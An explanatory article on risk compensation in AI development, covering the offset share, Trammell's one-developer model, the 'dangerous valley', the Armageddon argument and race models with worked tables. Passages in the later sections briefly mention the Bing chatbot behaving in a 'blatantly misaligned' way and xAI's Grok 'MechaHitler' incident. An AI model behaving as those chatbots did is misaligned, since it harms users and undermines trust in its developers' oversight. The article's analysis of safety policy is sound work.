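# Risk compensation in AI development when safety technology improves

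## What risk compensation is and how it applies to AI

Risk compensation is people's tendency to take more risk when an activity becomes safer. A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, saving time but giving up some of the safety the brakes could have added. In AI development, the concern is that better safety technology will encourage companies to build stronger systems, release them sooner or drop other precautions. That response could cancel some or all of the safety gain, or even leave the overall risk higher than before.

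Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds models of AI competition, described a scenario in which researchers discover how to make many, though not all, AI systems act according to human values with a fairly small loss in performance. They share the method with every relevant company and government. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before, even though the method still works and everybody knows it. The group's explanation starts with risk compensation. The breakthrough let each company build either the same system at lower risk or a more powerful system at the old risk, and a company with rivals has good reason to build the more powerful one.

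### From car safety to AI

Economists also call risk compensation the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman of the University of Chicago. In 1975 Peltzman argued that the seat belts and other devices that US rules had required in cars since the 1960s led people to drive more recklessly, and that deaths outside cars rose as deaths inside them fell. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work" in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, but says his critics accept the basic theory and dispute the size of drivers' response.

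The idea came into writing on AI largely through models of technology races, in which developers trade safety against their chance of arriving first. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, trace that literature to a 2016 paper by Armstrong and colleagues. The puzzle above introduces one such model, which readers can try in the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022) by Trager, Bova and colleagues. The economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, also credits Guest and colleagues, who in 2023 discussed the same thing as "the dangerous valley problem". Trammell thought this work lacked an explanation of why even a developer with no competitors might respond to better safety by taking more risk. He added that he did not know whether the effect is large or small in AI.

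### The main quantities

Safety technology means any method that lowers the chance of catastrophe from a system of a given capability, such as a filter that blocks requests for help building a weapon. The safety level, S, is how much of this technology is available, so a higher S means less risk at the same capability.

Capability is what a system can do, such as write and repair a large computer program without help. Deployment speed is how soon a developer releases a system. A company that used to spend six months testing its models and now releases models one month after training them has raised its deployment speed. A system can do more damage if it is more capable or more widely used, so Trammell combines capability and breadth of deployment in a single quantity, the capability choice, C. The survival probability, P, is the chance that no catastrophe happens, and it depends on both S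 and C.

Developers usually have to give up some performance, money or time to make a system safe. This loss is called the safety tax. For example, if a company uses computing time to test a model for dangerous behaviour, it cannot use that time to train a better model. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model of this trade-off in which developers divide their spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they do against their rivals.

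A safety subsidy is support from a government or a philanthropist that makes safety measures cheaper or better, such as a grant that pays for safety tests. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidies to careful companies do not reliably reduce risk when those companies are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

### The direct effect, the behavioural effect and the offset share

The total change in risk from a safety improvement is the sum of two effects. The direct effect is the change that would occur if everyone behaved as before. The behavioural effect is the further change caused by people behaving differently.

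For AI, suppose that the safety level rises from S₀ to S₁ and that the developer responds by moving its capability choice from C₀ to C₁. The change in the survival probability is then:

P(S₁, C₁) − P(S₀, C₀) = [P(S₁, C₀) − P(S₀, C₀)] + [P(S₁, C₁) − P(S₁, C₀)]

The bracket in which C stays at C₀ is the direct effect. The bracket in which C changes and S stays at S₁ is the behavioural effect, which is negative if the developer responds by taking on more capability.

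The offset share is the fraction of a safety measure's direct risk reduction that changes in behaviour undo. Suppose a traffic rule would prevent 20 deaths a year if nobody changed how they drove, but it prevents only 5. Changes in driving have undone 15 of the 20, so the offset share is 15/20, or 75%. The same arithmetic works for probabilities. In an invented example, a planned AI system carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a new safeguard would cut this to 4%. The developer responds by building a stronger system instead, and the chance ends up at 7%. The direct effect was a reduction of 6 percentage points and the developer's response undid 3 of them, so the offset share is 50%.

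Traffic researchers have used the same accounting for decades. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, wrote the actual change in safety as (1 + f) times the change that engineers would expect from unchanged behaviour, where f stands for the feedback from road users. The offset share is simply −f. With the rule that should prevent 20 deaths, the possible outcomes look like this:

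| Deaths prevented | Offset share | Evans's f | Kind of offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 0 | None |
| 5 | 75% | −0.75 | Partial |
| 0 | 100% | −1 | Full |
| −4 (four more people die) | 120% | −1.2 | More than full |

In traffic, risk compensation usually offsets only part of a safety measure's benefit. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting after the US introduced car safety rules, but the engineering gains were much larger. The offset can also be negative, because people sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more care. Evans suggests that fastening a seat belt may remind a driver that crashes happen.

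Writers on AI disagree about how likely backfire is, meaning an offset that more than cancels the safety gain. Modeling Cooperation can produce backfire in its model only under restrictive assumptions and considers it highly unlikely in practice. Trammell thinks people should sometimes expect it, at least where a developer is holding back a lot because it fears a catastrophe, although he too guesses that the offset is usually partial.

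One way to misread the offset share is to treat every disappointing result as risk compensation. If the rule prevents 5 deaths where engineers predicted 20, drivers may have become more reckless, or the engineers may have been too optimistic about the rule. Evans avoided the term "risk compensation" because it names the effect after one possible explanation for it, and preferred "human behavior feedback".

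Trammell points out that people respond to safety work only after a lag, and that risk is lower in the meantime. A researcher who looks for the offset a month after publishing a safety method will probably find none, whether or not there is one three years later.

Risk compensation can happen even when nobody makes a mistake. A developer that knows exactly how well a safeguard works may still decide to trade some of the added safety for more capability, just as a driver who understands his brakes perfectly may decide to drive faster. Overconfidence in a safeguard can make the effect bigger.

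Safety technology can still be valuable when the offset is 100%, because the offset share measures only the effect on risk. In Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, David Henderson recalls raising this with Peltzman at the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results. Henderson argued that driving faster has a benefit because it saves time. A more capable AI system may likewise be worth a lot to its users.

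### Four things that are not risk compensation

Moral hazard is probably the concept closest to risk compensation. *What do we mean when we talk about the moral hazard* (Tsipiras and Grant, 2022) gives the economic definition, in which insured people take more risks because they no longer bear the full consequences. A law capping the damages that AI companies owe after a disaster would shift part of the harm from the company to other people without making a disaster less likely at any given level of capability, whereas a better safeguard would make it less likely. The two effects can occur together, since a developer that responds to a safeguard by building a more powerful system is partly risking other people's lives. Modeling Cooperation lists harm to outsiders among the factors that make new technologies especially prone to risk compensation.

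Crowding out happens when a developer cuts its own safety work because others supply some. Suppose a university publishes a free set of tests for dangerous behaviour, and a company responds by closing the team that was writing its own. The company's system is no more capable than before, but S has risen by less than the university's contribution. Trammell separates the two responses by studying a developer that does no safety work of its own, so there is nothing to crowd out and any response has to come through C. Real companies can respond in both ways at once, and a count of accidents alone would not show which response caused the shortfall.

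Risk homeostasis is a much stronger claim than risk compensation, which doesn't predict how much of a safety gain people will offset. Under risk homeostasis, the long-run offset is always 100%, so risk returns to exactly its old level. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), the psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that the accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the level of risk that a population is willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this level to a thermostat setting. A slow heating system may let the temperature swing, but only a new setting changes the average. On this theory, only safety measures that make people want less risk have a lasting effect.

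The encyclopaedia also gives the hypothetical example of a cigarette that is half as deadly, to which smokers respond by smoking twice as much. The risk per smoker stays the same, which is an offset of 100%. Because the safer cigarette also leads more people to start smoking and fewer to quit, deaths from smoking in the whole population rise (until, according to the theory, people cut back on other unhealthy habits). The offset share therefore depends on whether risk is measured per cigarette, per smoker or across the population. Similarly, an AI safeguard could make each system less dangerous but lead companies to deploy so many more systems that the total danger grows.

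Finally, risk compensation is distinct from safety research directly improving capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes AI more reliable. Trammell suggests that it may therefore have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have, which would be risk compensation. Trammell treats it as a separate possibility that RLHF also helped companies develop more advanced capabilities. The two cases differ in whether the company could already have built the stronger system and was holding it back because of the danger. If it was, the safety work made it more willing to take a risk. If it could not have built the system, the safety work gave it a new ability, which can raise risk even if the company is as cautious as before.

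### Three views of the effect in AI

People who agree on these definitions can still disagree about how large the offset is likely to be. Some think backfire is possible even for a developer with no rivals, because safer technology makes it worthwhile to attempt much more. Others think competition cancels the safety gain, as in the race model that UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes, where each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter. A third group thinks safety advances still lower risk on balance, because developers usually offset only part of the gain and sometimes cannot offset any.

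Risk compensation depends largely on whether fear of a catastrophe is holding developers back. Modeling Cooperation uses the term "performance boundary" for the point beyond which more performance is impossible or too costly. A company that is already at this boundary, regardless of the danger, cannot respond to a safety advance by going further. In 2024, a reader of Trammell's post similarly objected that risk compensation needs "meaningful restraint", which the reader did not think AI developers were showing. Trammell agreed that there was not much restraint at the time, but he thought there was a good chance that both restraint and the offset would grow once developers could build systems that promised enormous benefits and also carried large risks.

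## The case that better safety can raise risk even with a single developer

Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* models a single developer that responds to better safety technology by adding so much capability that a catastrophe becomes more likely. The developer has no competitors, so it doesn't need to give up the safety benefit to win a race. It also knows exactly how dangerous its system is and would rather have no AI than a catastrophe.

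### The one-developer model

People outside the company set the safety level, S, and then the developer chooses the capability level, C. The system it deploys either causes a catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe.

Trammell counts a catastrophe as worth 0 to the developer. If there is no catastrophe, the outcome is worth C + k, where C is the system's capability and k, the value without AI, is how much better the developer rates life without the AI system than a catastrophe. Capability has no natural unit, so one unit of C is the increase in capability that makes the developer one unit better off. C = 0 stands for the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe, which need not mean having no AI at all.

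The probability of survival in the model is P = exp(−C/S), where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Survival is certain at C = 0. Its probability falls as C rises, but more slowly when S is high.

The developer wants the highest expected value, which is the value of surviving times the chance of surviving:

(C + k) × exp(−C/S)

The derivative with respect to C shows whether a little more capability would help:

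exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S]

More capability is worth having as long as the bracket is positive, and the developer should stop when the bracket reaches zero. That happens when C + k = S, so the best choice is C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, this formula gives a negative number, and the developer chooses C = 0 instead. Putting C = S − k back into the survival formula gives:

P = exp(−(1 − k/S))

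If k is positive, raising S makes k/S smaller, and that makes P smaller too. Better safety has lowered the chance of survival.

An example with invented numbers shows why the developer would want this. Suppose k = 1 and a breakthrough doubles S from 2 to 4. The developer's options are:

| C | Survival at S = 2 | Expected value at S = 2 | Survival at S = 4 | Expected value at S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
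| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 61% | 1.21 | 78% | 1.56 |
| 2 | 37% | 1.10 | 61% | 1.82 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.89 | 47% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.68 | 37% | 1.84 |

Before the breakthrough, the developer does best with C = 1. If it kept C = 1 afterwards, the survival probability would rise from 61% to 78%. But C = 3 is now worth more to the developer, even though the survival probability is then only 47%. The direct effect of the breakthrough adds 17.2 percentage points and the developer's response subtracts 30.6, so the offset share is about 178%.

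The sign of k decides which way the survival probability moves. Here is the same doubling of S for three developers:

| k | C before and after | Survival before and after | Survival if C had not changed | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 3 | 61% → 47% | 78% | 178% |
| 0 | 2 → 4 | 37% → 37% | 61% | 100% |
| −1 | 3 → 5 | 22% → 29% | 47% | 75% |

The difference comes from where the developer stops adding capability. It stops when a bit more C would raise the value of surviving by the same percentage as it lowers the chance of surviving, which happens when C + k equals S. If S doubles, C + k must double too. With k = 0, C itself doubles, so C/S stays the same and survival stays at 37%. With k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 triples C, from 1 to 3. With k = −1, the same change in S raises C by only two thirds, from 3 to 5.

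A negative k means the developer thinks life without AI is worse than a catastrophe. Trammell considers a positive k more typical, so backfire is the usual result in his model. He suggests that k might be higher for American developers than for Chinese ones because the US is richer. If so, the same kind of safety advance would cause more risk compensation among American developers.

Backfire can also occur when the initial risk is zero. A developer with a positive k does nothing dangerous until S exceeds k. Trammell compares this to aviation: if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. The offset share is undefined here because a safety improvement has no direct effect on an activity nobody is doing.

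### Safety as a price cut on capability

Trammell explains the result with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. A government wants people to eat more carrots, so it pays for better carrot-farming technology, and land that used to grow 1 carrot now grows 1.2. Carrots get cheaper, so the shopper will probably buy more of them, but she could buy more or fewer potatoes. If she thinks the two vegetables are nearly interchangeable, she replaces some of her potatoes with carrots. If she likes a certain ratio in her stew, she spends some of the money she saves on extra potatoes.

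The developer is like the shopper, with capability in place of carrots and survival in place of potatoes. In the table of options above, the chance of survival is 61% with C = 1 when S is 2, and with C = 2 when S is 4. Doubling S lets the developer have twice as much capability at the same risk, just as halving the price of carrots lets the shopper buy twice as many for the same money. Trammell therefore compares safety work to the carrot technology, which a government should pay for when its goal is more carrots rather than more potatoes.

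When k = 0, the developer's expected value is C × P, so neither capability nor survival has value without the other. A developer with these preferences uses the whole improvement in safety technology to increase capability and keeps its survival probability fixed. When k is positive, survival has value even without capability. The developer therefore chooses a high survival probability when each gain in capability would reduce it a lot, and accepts a lower one when better safety technology makes that reduction smaller.

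The result doesn't depend on the exact formula for P. Trammell's condition is that an increase in S must let the developer multiply C by some factor without changing P, and that this factor must be the same for every starting value of C. The formula P = 1 − C²/S meets this condition. Under this formula, with k = 0, the survival probability is two thirds however high S is. With k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 lowers survival from about 85% to 81%, an offset of roughly 150%.

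In addition to this condition, Trammell's results require survival to fall fast enough at high levels of C that some finite level is best. He says that they also hold for P = S/(C + S), which meets the condition. But with this formula, whenever S is above k, more capability always raises the developer's expected value, so the developer never wants to stop.

Some safeguards make a system safer without reducing the added risk of moving to a stronger one. Suppose the developer with k = 1 and S = 2 gets a new safeguard that works only on systems up to C = 1, where it raises survival from 61% to 78%. The developer's expected value at C = 1 rises to 1.56, while every stronger system is still worth less than 1.21, so the developer stays at C = 1 and the offset is zero. Trammell recommends that anyone worried about risk compensation work on making the medium-capability system that the company was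 going to deploy anyway much safer, without doing the same for the stronger system it was holding back. He adds that there are other reasons to work on the strongest systems, and he expects most safety improvements to reduce the added risk of greater capability over at least part of the range. Survival is already certain at C = 0, so an improvement can't raise it there and must raise it more at some higher level.

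### Large benefits and a quick response

The model lets the benefits of capability grow without limit, and the risk the developer accepts depends heavily on the size of those benefits. The developer reaches a 39% risk of catastrophe only when S is twice k. At that point C equals k, so it accepts this risk for a system that would double the value of its life compared with having no AI. For a system that adds a tenth to that value, it would accept a risk of about 9%. If no system could add more than a tenth, the risk would peak at about 9% and further safety work would reduce it. This is the main reason people who accept the model can still expect safety advances to help.

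So the model predicts a large backfire where people are giving up something very valuable because of the danger. Trammell's example is heroin. It is apparently more enjoyable than alcohol, but people use it much less, presumably because it is so dangerous, and it kills fewer people. Trammell thinks that if heroin were made exactly as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular than alcohol is now and eventually kill more people than alcohol does now. This is a thought experiment, but the prediction seems reasonable. It is an open question whether AI developers are passing up anything comparable.

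The result also depends on the developer seeing the new S before it chooses C. If it had to commit to C first and outsiders then added safety work, the added work could only reduce risk, and survival in the k = 1 example would rise to 78% and stay there. Trammell thinks that people often picture safety work this way, and the lag before developers respond makes the picture partly right, since survival would be 78% until the developer revised its plans and 47% afterwards. Trammell doesn't claim that such a simple model is realistic for AI or anything else, but the model does show that rational behaviour doesn't limit the offset to 100%.

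### Developers that misjudge a safeguard

Real developers don't know S exactly. Suppose a developer always believes S is twice its true value, and so chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, doubling the true S from 2 to 4 raises C from 3 to 7 and lowers survival from 22% to 17%. Survival is far lower at both values of S than for the well-informed developer, whose survival probability fell from 61% to 47%. The safety improvement still backfires, but the offset share is smaller for the overconfident developer, at about 120%. Because that developer was already taking such big risks, the safeguard would have done more good if C had stayed the same, and the increase in C undoes a smaller share of that benefit.

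The outcome is worse if the developer overestimates how much a particular improvement has achieved. Suppose another developer also believes S is 4 when it is really 2, and so starts at C = 3. When the true S doubles, this developer thinks it has quadrupled to 16. It chooses C = 15, and survival drops to about 2%. A developer that underestimates an improvement will respond to it less, so Trammell would prefer, other things equal, safety work that people underrate. At the extreme, the work would be done in secret, but a developer can't use a safeguard it doesn't know about.

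Correcting a developer's overestimate of S can reduce risk without any new safety technology. If tests convince the developer that S is 2, not 4, it lowers C from 3 back to 1, and the chance of survival rises from 22% to 61%. Trammell mentions evaluations of AI models as one way to tell decision-makers that a system is riskier than they think.

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe several ways work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) could create a false sense of security. One is through a technique that works on today's systems but not on stronger ones. In their example, Microsoft could apparently have used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make its Bing chatbot less blatantly misaligned. They suggest that Microsoft's failure to do so may have been good for the world, because the chatbot's behaviour did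 little harm and made more people aware of the problem, whereas a fix that did not carry over to stronger systems might have reassured them too early.

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, applies similar reasoning to the choice of research topics. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow deployment while safety problems they understand remain unsolved, but other problems are too obscure for them to notice. Solving the problems they understand brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones, so Dai thinks this work may do more harm than good. In terms of Trammell's model, the developer's estimate of S rises by more than S does. Dai proposes making the obscure problems easier to see, which he considers almost as good as solving them.

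One reader replied that obvious problems don't seem to stop leaders from deploying. About a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot Grok, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders would deploy anyway, solving an obvious problem doesn't make deployment happen sooner, and Dai's argument against working on it mostly fails. Dai mentions another objection, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that researchers may need to solve some of the obvious problems before they can make progress on the obscure ones.

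### The dangerous valley

In Trammell's model, the developer can always adjust C a little. Guest and colleagues consider a simpler decision, in which a developer either deploys a profitable but risky system or doesn't. If the system is very unsafe, even a selfish developer won't deploy it, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If the system is very safe, the developer deploys it and society has little to fear from accidents. Guest and colleagues call the range in between the "dangerous valley", where the system is safe enough for the developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society.

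The valley exists because the developer bears only part of the harm. Suppose a system would add 2 units of value if it worked, and the probability of survival is P. The developer would lose 1 unit in a catastrophe (k = 1), so it compares a chance P of getting 3 with a certainty of 1, and deploys if P is above one third. Society as a whole would lose 4 units (k = 4), so its choice is between a chance P of getting 6 and a certainty of 4, and deployment is worthwhile only if P is above two thirds. If P is 30%, the developer doesn't deploy and nobody is in danger. A safeguard that raises P to 50% leads the developer to deploy, and the chance of catastrophe goes from 0 to 50%. A better safeguard that raised P to 80% would take society past the valley. Deployment would then be worthwhile for both the developer and society, although the chance of catastrophe would be 20%, compared with zero if the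 system weren't deployed.

Trammell's result doesn't depend on this conflict of interest. Even if his developer risks only what it values itself, its chance of survival falls when safety technology improves. The developer is better off by its own standards, because its expected value rises from 1.21 to 1.89, so whether the extra risk is a loss to society is a separate question.

Guest and colleagues assume that the developer understands the risk fairly accurately, though they note that a developer could also enter the valley by mistake. They think the same problem can arise before deployment, when a company decides whether to begin or continue training a model that might be dangerous even in the lab. Regulators and others who influence these decisions can make the same choice. They still expect public support for alignment work to be highly beneficial, as long as governments and funders take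 the problem seriously.

Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* has a similar name to the valley that Guest and colleagues describe, but it concerns a different problem. Its example is a self-driving car that makes the right decision 99% of the time. The owner has to grab the wheel every day, so she stays alert. If the car is right 99.99% of the time, she has to step in only one day in a hundred, and by then she may have stopped paying attention. The improvement makes her less watchful over a system already in use, whereas in Guest and colleagues' valley it leads the developer to deploy the system in the first place.

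### The Armageddon argument

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), argues that safety measures can make things worse even if no developer changes its plans. It begins with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks you for chalk. You shouldn't give it to her, because it will help her get higher but can't save her from falling eventually. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but if she falls from much higher up, she will die.

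Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. AI will have a safety failure. The paper defines this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails, because they delay the failure while AI keeps getting more powerful.
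4. If you expect an action to make things go worse, you shouldn't do it.

It follows that people shouldn't work on AI safety, or at least not on measures of this kind. Cappelen and colleagues, who published the argument in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, treat it as a puzzle because its premises look plausible and its conclusion absurd. Anyone who rejects the conclusion should therefore say which premise is wrong. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, since clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

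The Armageddon argument does not describe risk compensation in the usual sense. Trammell's developer responds to a safeguard by choosing a higher C. In the Armageddon argument, AI gets more powerful on the same schedule as before, and the safeguard changes only when the failure happens. This makes the catastrophe bigger but leaves its probability at 100%, so the offset share, which measures changes in probability, can't capture the effect.

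Optimists reject the premise that failure is certain, because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safeguards depend on fallible people, such as the programmers who write the safety code and the regulators who set the rules. They add that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve because it requires ever more precision, while causing damage requires none. They also argue that using powerful AI for protection wouldn't solve the problem. The protective AI may be stronger than the dangerous one on most days, but one bad day is enough for a disaster, and the later it comes, the worse it is.

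Others accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, like someone who puts a net under the climber. The paper argues that nets have the same problems, and that some damage, such as loss of life, cannot be undone. It makes an exception for measures that work like handles fixed to the rock. Handles help the climber get higher, but she can also grab them to slow her fall, so falling from higher up is not necessarily worse. Some AI safeguards may well be like handles. A reliable way to shut down a misbehaving system, for instance, could give a company the confidence to build stronger systems and also limit the harm when one fails.

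A third group grants that safety measures make the first failure worse but cares about the total harm. The paper considers a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, you obviously should, even though the first successful attack will then hit 30,000 people instead of 2,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that AI disasters are not certain, as the attacks are, and that an early disaster might lead to precautions that prevent a later one. In response to people who expect to learn from failures, they argue that if using chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb.

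That reply works for a climber because she starts again from the ground after each fall. An AI company that has had an accident still has its chips, code and staff, and its next system could be about as powerful as the one that failed. Withholding safety measures would then add an early disaster without making later ones smaller, unless the early disaster led people to stop or become much more careful. The argument therefore depends heavily on how people respond to a first failure. It also doesn't count against stopping AI development. A reader in an online discussion of Cappelen and colleagues' paper objected that a pause is the main safety measure some of the most worried people want, and the paper lists a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies that might follow from its argument.

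The argument can work even if failure isn't certain. Suppose that AI would kill 10,000 people if it failed early and a million if it failed later, and that there would be only one failure. A safeguard that prevents the early failure increases expected deaths if it leaves more than a 1% chance of the later one. If the later failure would kill only 20,000, the threshold is 50%. When failure is uncertain, the conclusion depends on how much the harm grows with delay compared with how much the safeguard lowers the chance of any failure, and nobody has good estimates of either.

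Whether failure is nearly certain depends partly on how far ahead one looks. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a possible alignment failure at any time over thousands of years in their response to critics of *AI Survival Stories* (2025), a paper on how humanity might survive powerful AI. A 0.1% chance of failure each year adds up to about 63% over 1,000 years and more than 99% over 5,000. But if safety work halved the yearly chance every century, the total would never exceed about 18%.

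## The case that competition turns safety gains into speed

Trammell's developer takes more risk when safety improves because it wants the benefits of a stronger system. A developer with rivals also has to consider that if it keeps its old plans after a safety breakthrough, a rival may use the same breakthrough to build a stronger system and win the market. Each developer may then take more risk than it would have alone, and everyone may end up no safer than before.

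Economists and political scientists study this problem with race models. In some, they make the technology safer and work out how the competitors respond. In others, they change something else, such as the number of firms, so any conclusion about safety technology has to be inferred. Showing that competition raises risk does not show that it cancels safety gains, because even a very dangerous race can keep most of the benefit of a safety breakthrough.

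### How rivals compete away a shared breakthrough

The safety-performance tradeoff model of Trager and colleagues starts from a curve showing the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. The model varies safety directly, and users can compare a race before and after a safety insight in the web app. A breakthrough shifts the curve, but competition can push companies to use the whole gain for performance. In one Modeling Cooperation scenario, a shared breakthrough leaves AI as risky as before.

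A hypothetical race that uses Trammell's survival formula shows how this can happen. Two developers choose capabilities C₁ and C₂, and either system could cause a catastrophe, so the probability of avoiding one is P = exp(−(C₁ + C₂)/S). If there is no catastrophe, each developer gets k = 1 plus a share of a prize worth 2. Its share is its capability divided by the total, so extra capability only helps a developer take some of the prize from its rival.

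Suppose both developers have capability C, so each gets half the prize and values survival at 2. A little more capability raises that value at a proportional rate of 1/(4C) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. Each developer stops when the two rates are equal, at C = S/4. Their combined capability is then S/2, so whatever S is, the chance of survival is exp(−1/2), or 61%.

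| S | C of each developer | Survival | Survival if C had stayed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 1 | 61% | 78% |
| 8 | 2 | 61% | 88% |

The offset share is 100%, and the developers gain nothing from the extra capability because each still gets half the prize. When S doubles from 2 to 4, each developer's expected value stays at 1.21. If both had kept C at 0.5, that value would have risen to 1.56. Trammell's single developer also gave up safety for capability, but it was better off by its own standards. Both rivals would prefer to keep the safety gain, but neither can do so by limiting only its own capability.

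The result changes once developers reach the performance boundary. Suppose nobody can build a system with C above 1. Raising S from 2 to 4 still doesn't improve survival, because both developers move up to the boundary. Raising S from 4 to 8 then increases survival from 61% to 78%, because neither can go further. In the web app, too, small safety insights may not make the world safer at first, and total safety rises only once making AI safe is cheap enough for companies to reach the boundary.

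Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies don't care much about safety and are therefore already at the boundary. If companies are holding back from the boundary, only the largest improvements are sure to help. A safety improvement might also help researchers develop new technology that moves the boundary. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation in that case, but probably less than when companies are far from the boundary.

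Modeling Cooperation doubts that safety improvements will backfire in practice, because in its model they do so only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. A safeguard that worked on today's chatbots but not on stronger systems, for example, would not meet the first condition.

The rule for who wins also affects how dangerous a race is to begin with. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a much better chance of victory. They varied what states know about each other's capabilities, so they didn't test a safety improvement. In the invented race, dividing the prize in proportion to the squares of the capabilities would make small leads more valuable. Survival would fall from 61% to 37% at every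 value of S, so the offset share would still be 100%.

### Waiting, deploying cautiously or deploying fully

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race between two states in which safety improvements can backfire. The states compete to be the first to use a technology such as an autonomous weapon, and each can delay using it until it understands the technology better.

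Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. A state at level 2 can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build ("full deployment"). A state at level 1 can only wait or deploy fully, because it doesn't know enough to build a weaker version that works. Deployment can win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster for both states. A stronger version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster. If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the stronger version gets the first chance to end the race. If the versions are equally strong, each state is equally likely to go first. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

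The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. The number e, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. Enmity would be low between two allies and high between two hostile powers.

In Stafford and colleagues' main example, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. The weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, and e is 0.3. They then vary the risk of full deployment. Below about 17%, both states always deploy fully. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader deploys the weaker version, but both deploy fully if the laggard catches up. Above about 20%, neither state deploys while one is behind, and both deploy the weaker version if they are tied.

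Their settings also include a 25% chance of moving up a level each period, a 50% chance that deploying level 1 technology fails harmlessly, and a 5% chance for level 2 technology. From these settings one can calculate the chance that the race ends in disaster:

| Risk of full deployment | Behaviour when e = 0.3 | Chance of disaster when e = 0.3 | Chance of disaster when e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
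| 22% | Both wait; weaker version if tied | 3.7% | 23.5% |
| 18% | Leader uses weaker version, laggard waits; full deployment if tied | 9.4% | 19.3% |
| 16% | Both always deploy fully | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 10% | Both always deploy fully | 10.7% | 10.7% |

When e is 0.3, a safety improvement that cuts the risk of full deployment from 22% to 16% raises the chance of disaster from 3.7% to 17.1%. Nobody was deploying fully at 22%, so the improvement has no direct effect and the offset share is undefined. A cut from 18% to 16% has a small direct effect, about 0.3 percentage points, because the states deploy fully only if they are tied. Their response then adds about 8 points to the chance of disaster, for an offset share of roughly 2,900%.

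The calculation for a tie shows why a state switches to full deployment as the risk falls. Suppose both states are at level 2 and plan to use the weaker version. Each faces an 8.7% chance of disaster and a 45.6% chance of losing, so its expected loss is 0.087 + 0.456 × 0.3, or about 0.224. A state that switches to full deployment gets the first chance to end the race, and its attempt succeeds 95% of the time. Its expected loss is then about 0.014 more than the risk of full deployment. Switching therefore lowers its expected loss once that risk falls below about 21%, which is close to the point where Stafford and colleagues find that behaviour changes.

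The prospect of a dangerous tie also affects the leader's decisions. The leader can wait if it expects both states to use the weaker version in a tie, because letting the other state catch up would not be so bad. If it expects both to deploy the strongest version, it would rather try to win before the other state catches up. A safeguard for the strongest version can therefore cause a state to deploy the weaker version sooner, even though the weaker version is no safer than before.

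In Proposition 1, Stafford and colleagues proved a version of this result for tied states. It applies if the weaker version has a low risk and a middling chance of success. When the risk of full deployment is above a certain threshold, the states use the weaker version, and making full deployment a bit safer changes nothing. Once the risk falls just below the threshold, they deploy fully and the total risk jumps. Further safety improvements then reduce the risk from this higher level. The proof covers only ties, but their calculations over a wide range of settings give the same pattern when one state is behind.

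The model can have several equilibria, meaning combinations of plans in which neither state would gain by changing its own plan alone. Stafford and colleagues always look at the one with the lowest chance of disaster, so this backfire doesn't come from a failure to coordinate on a safer one. When full deployment becomes safe enough, the cautious equilibrium no longer exists.

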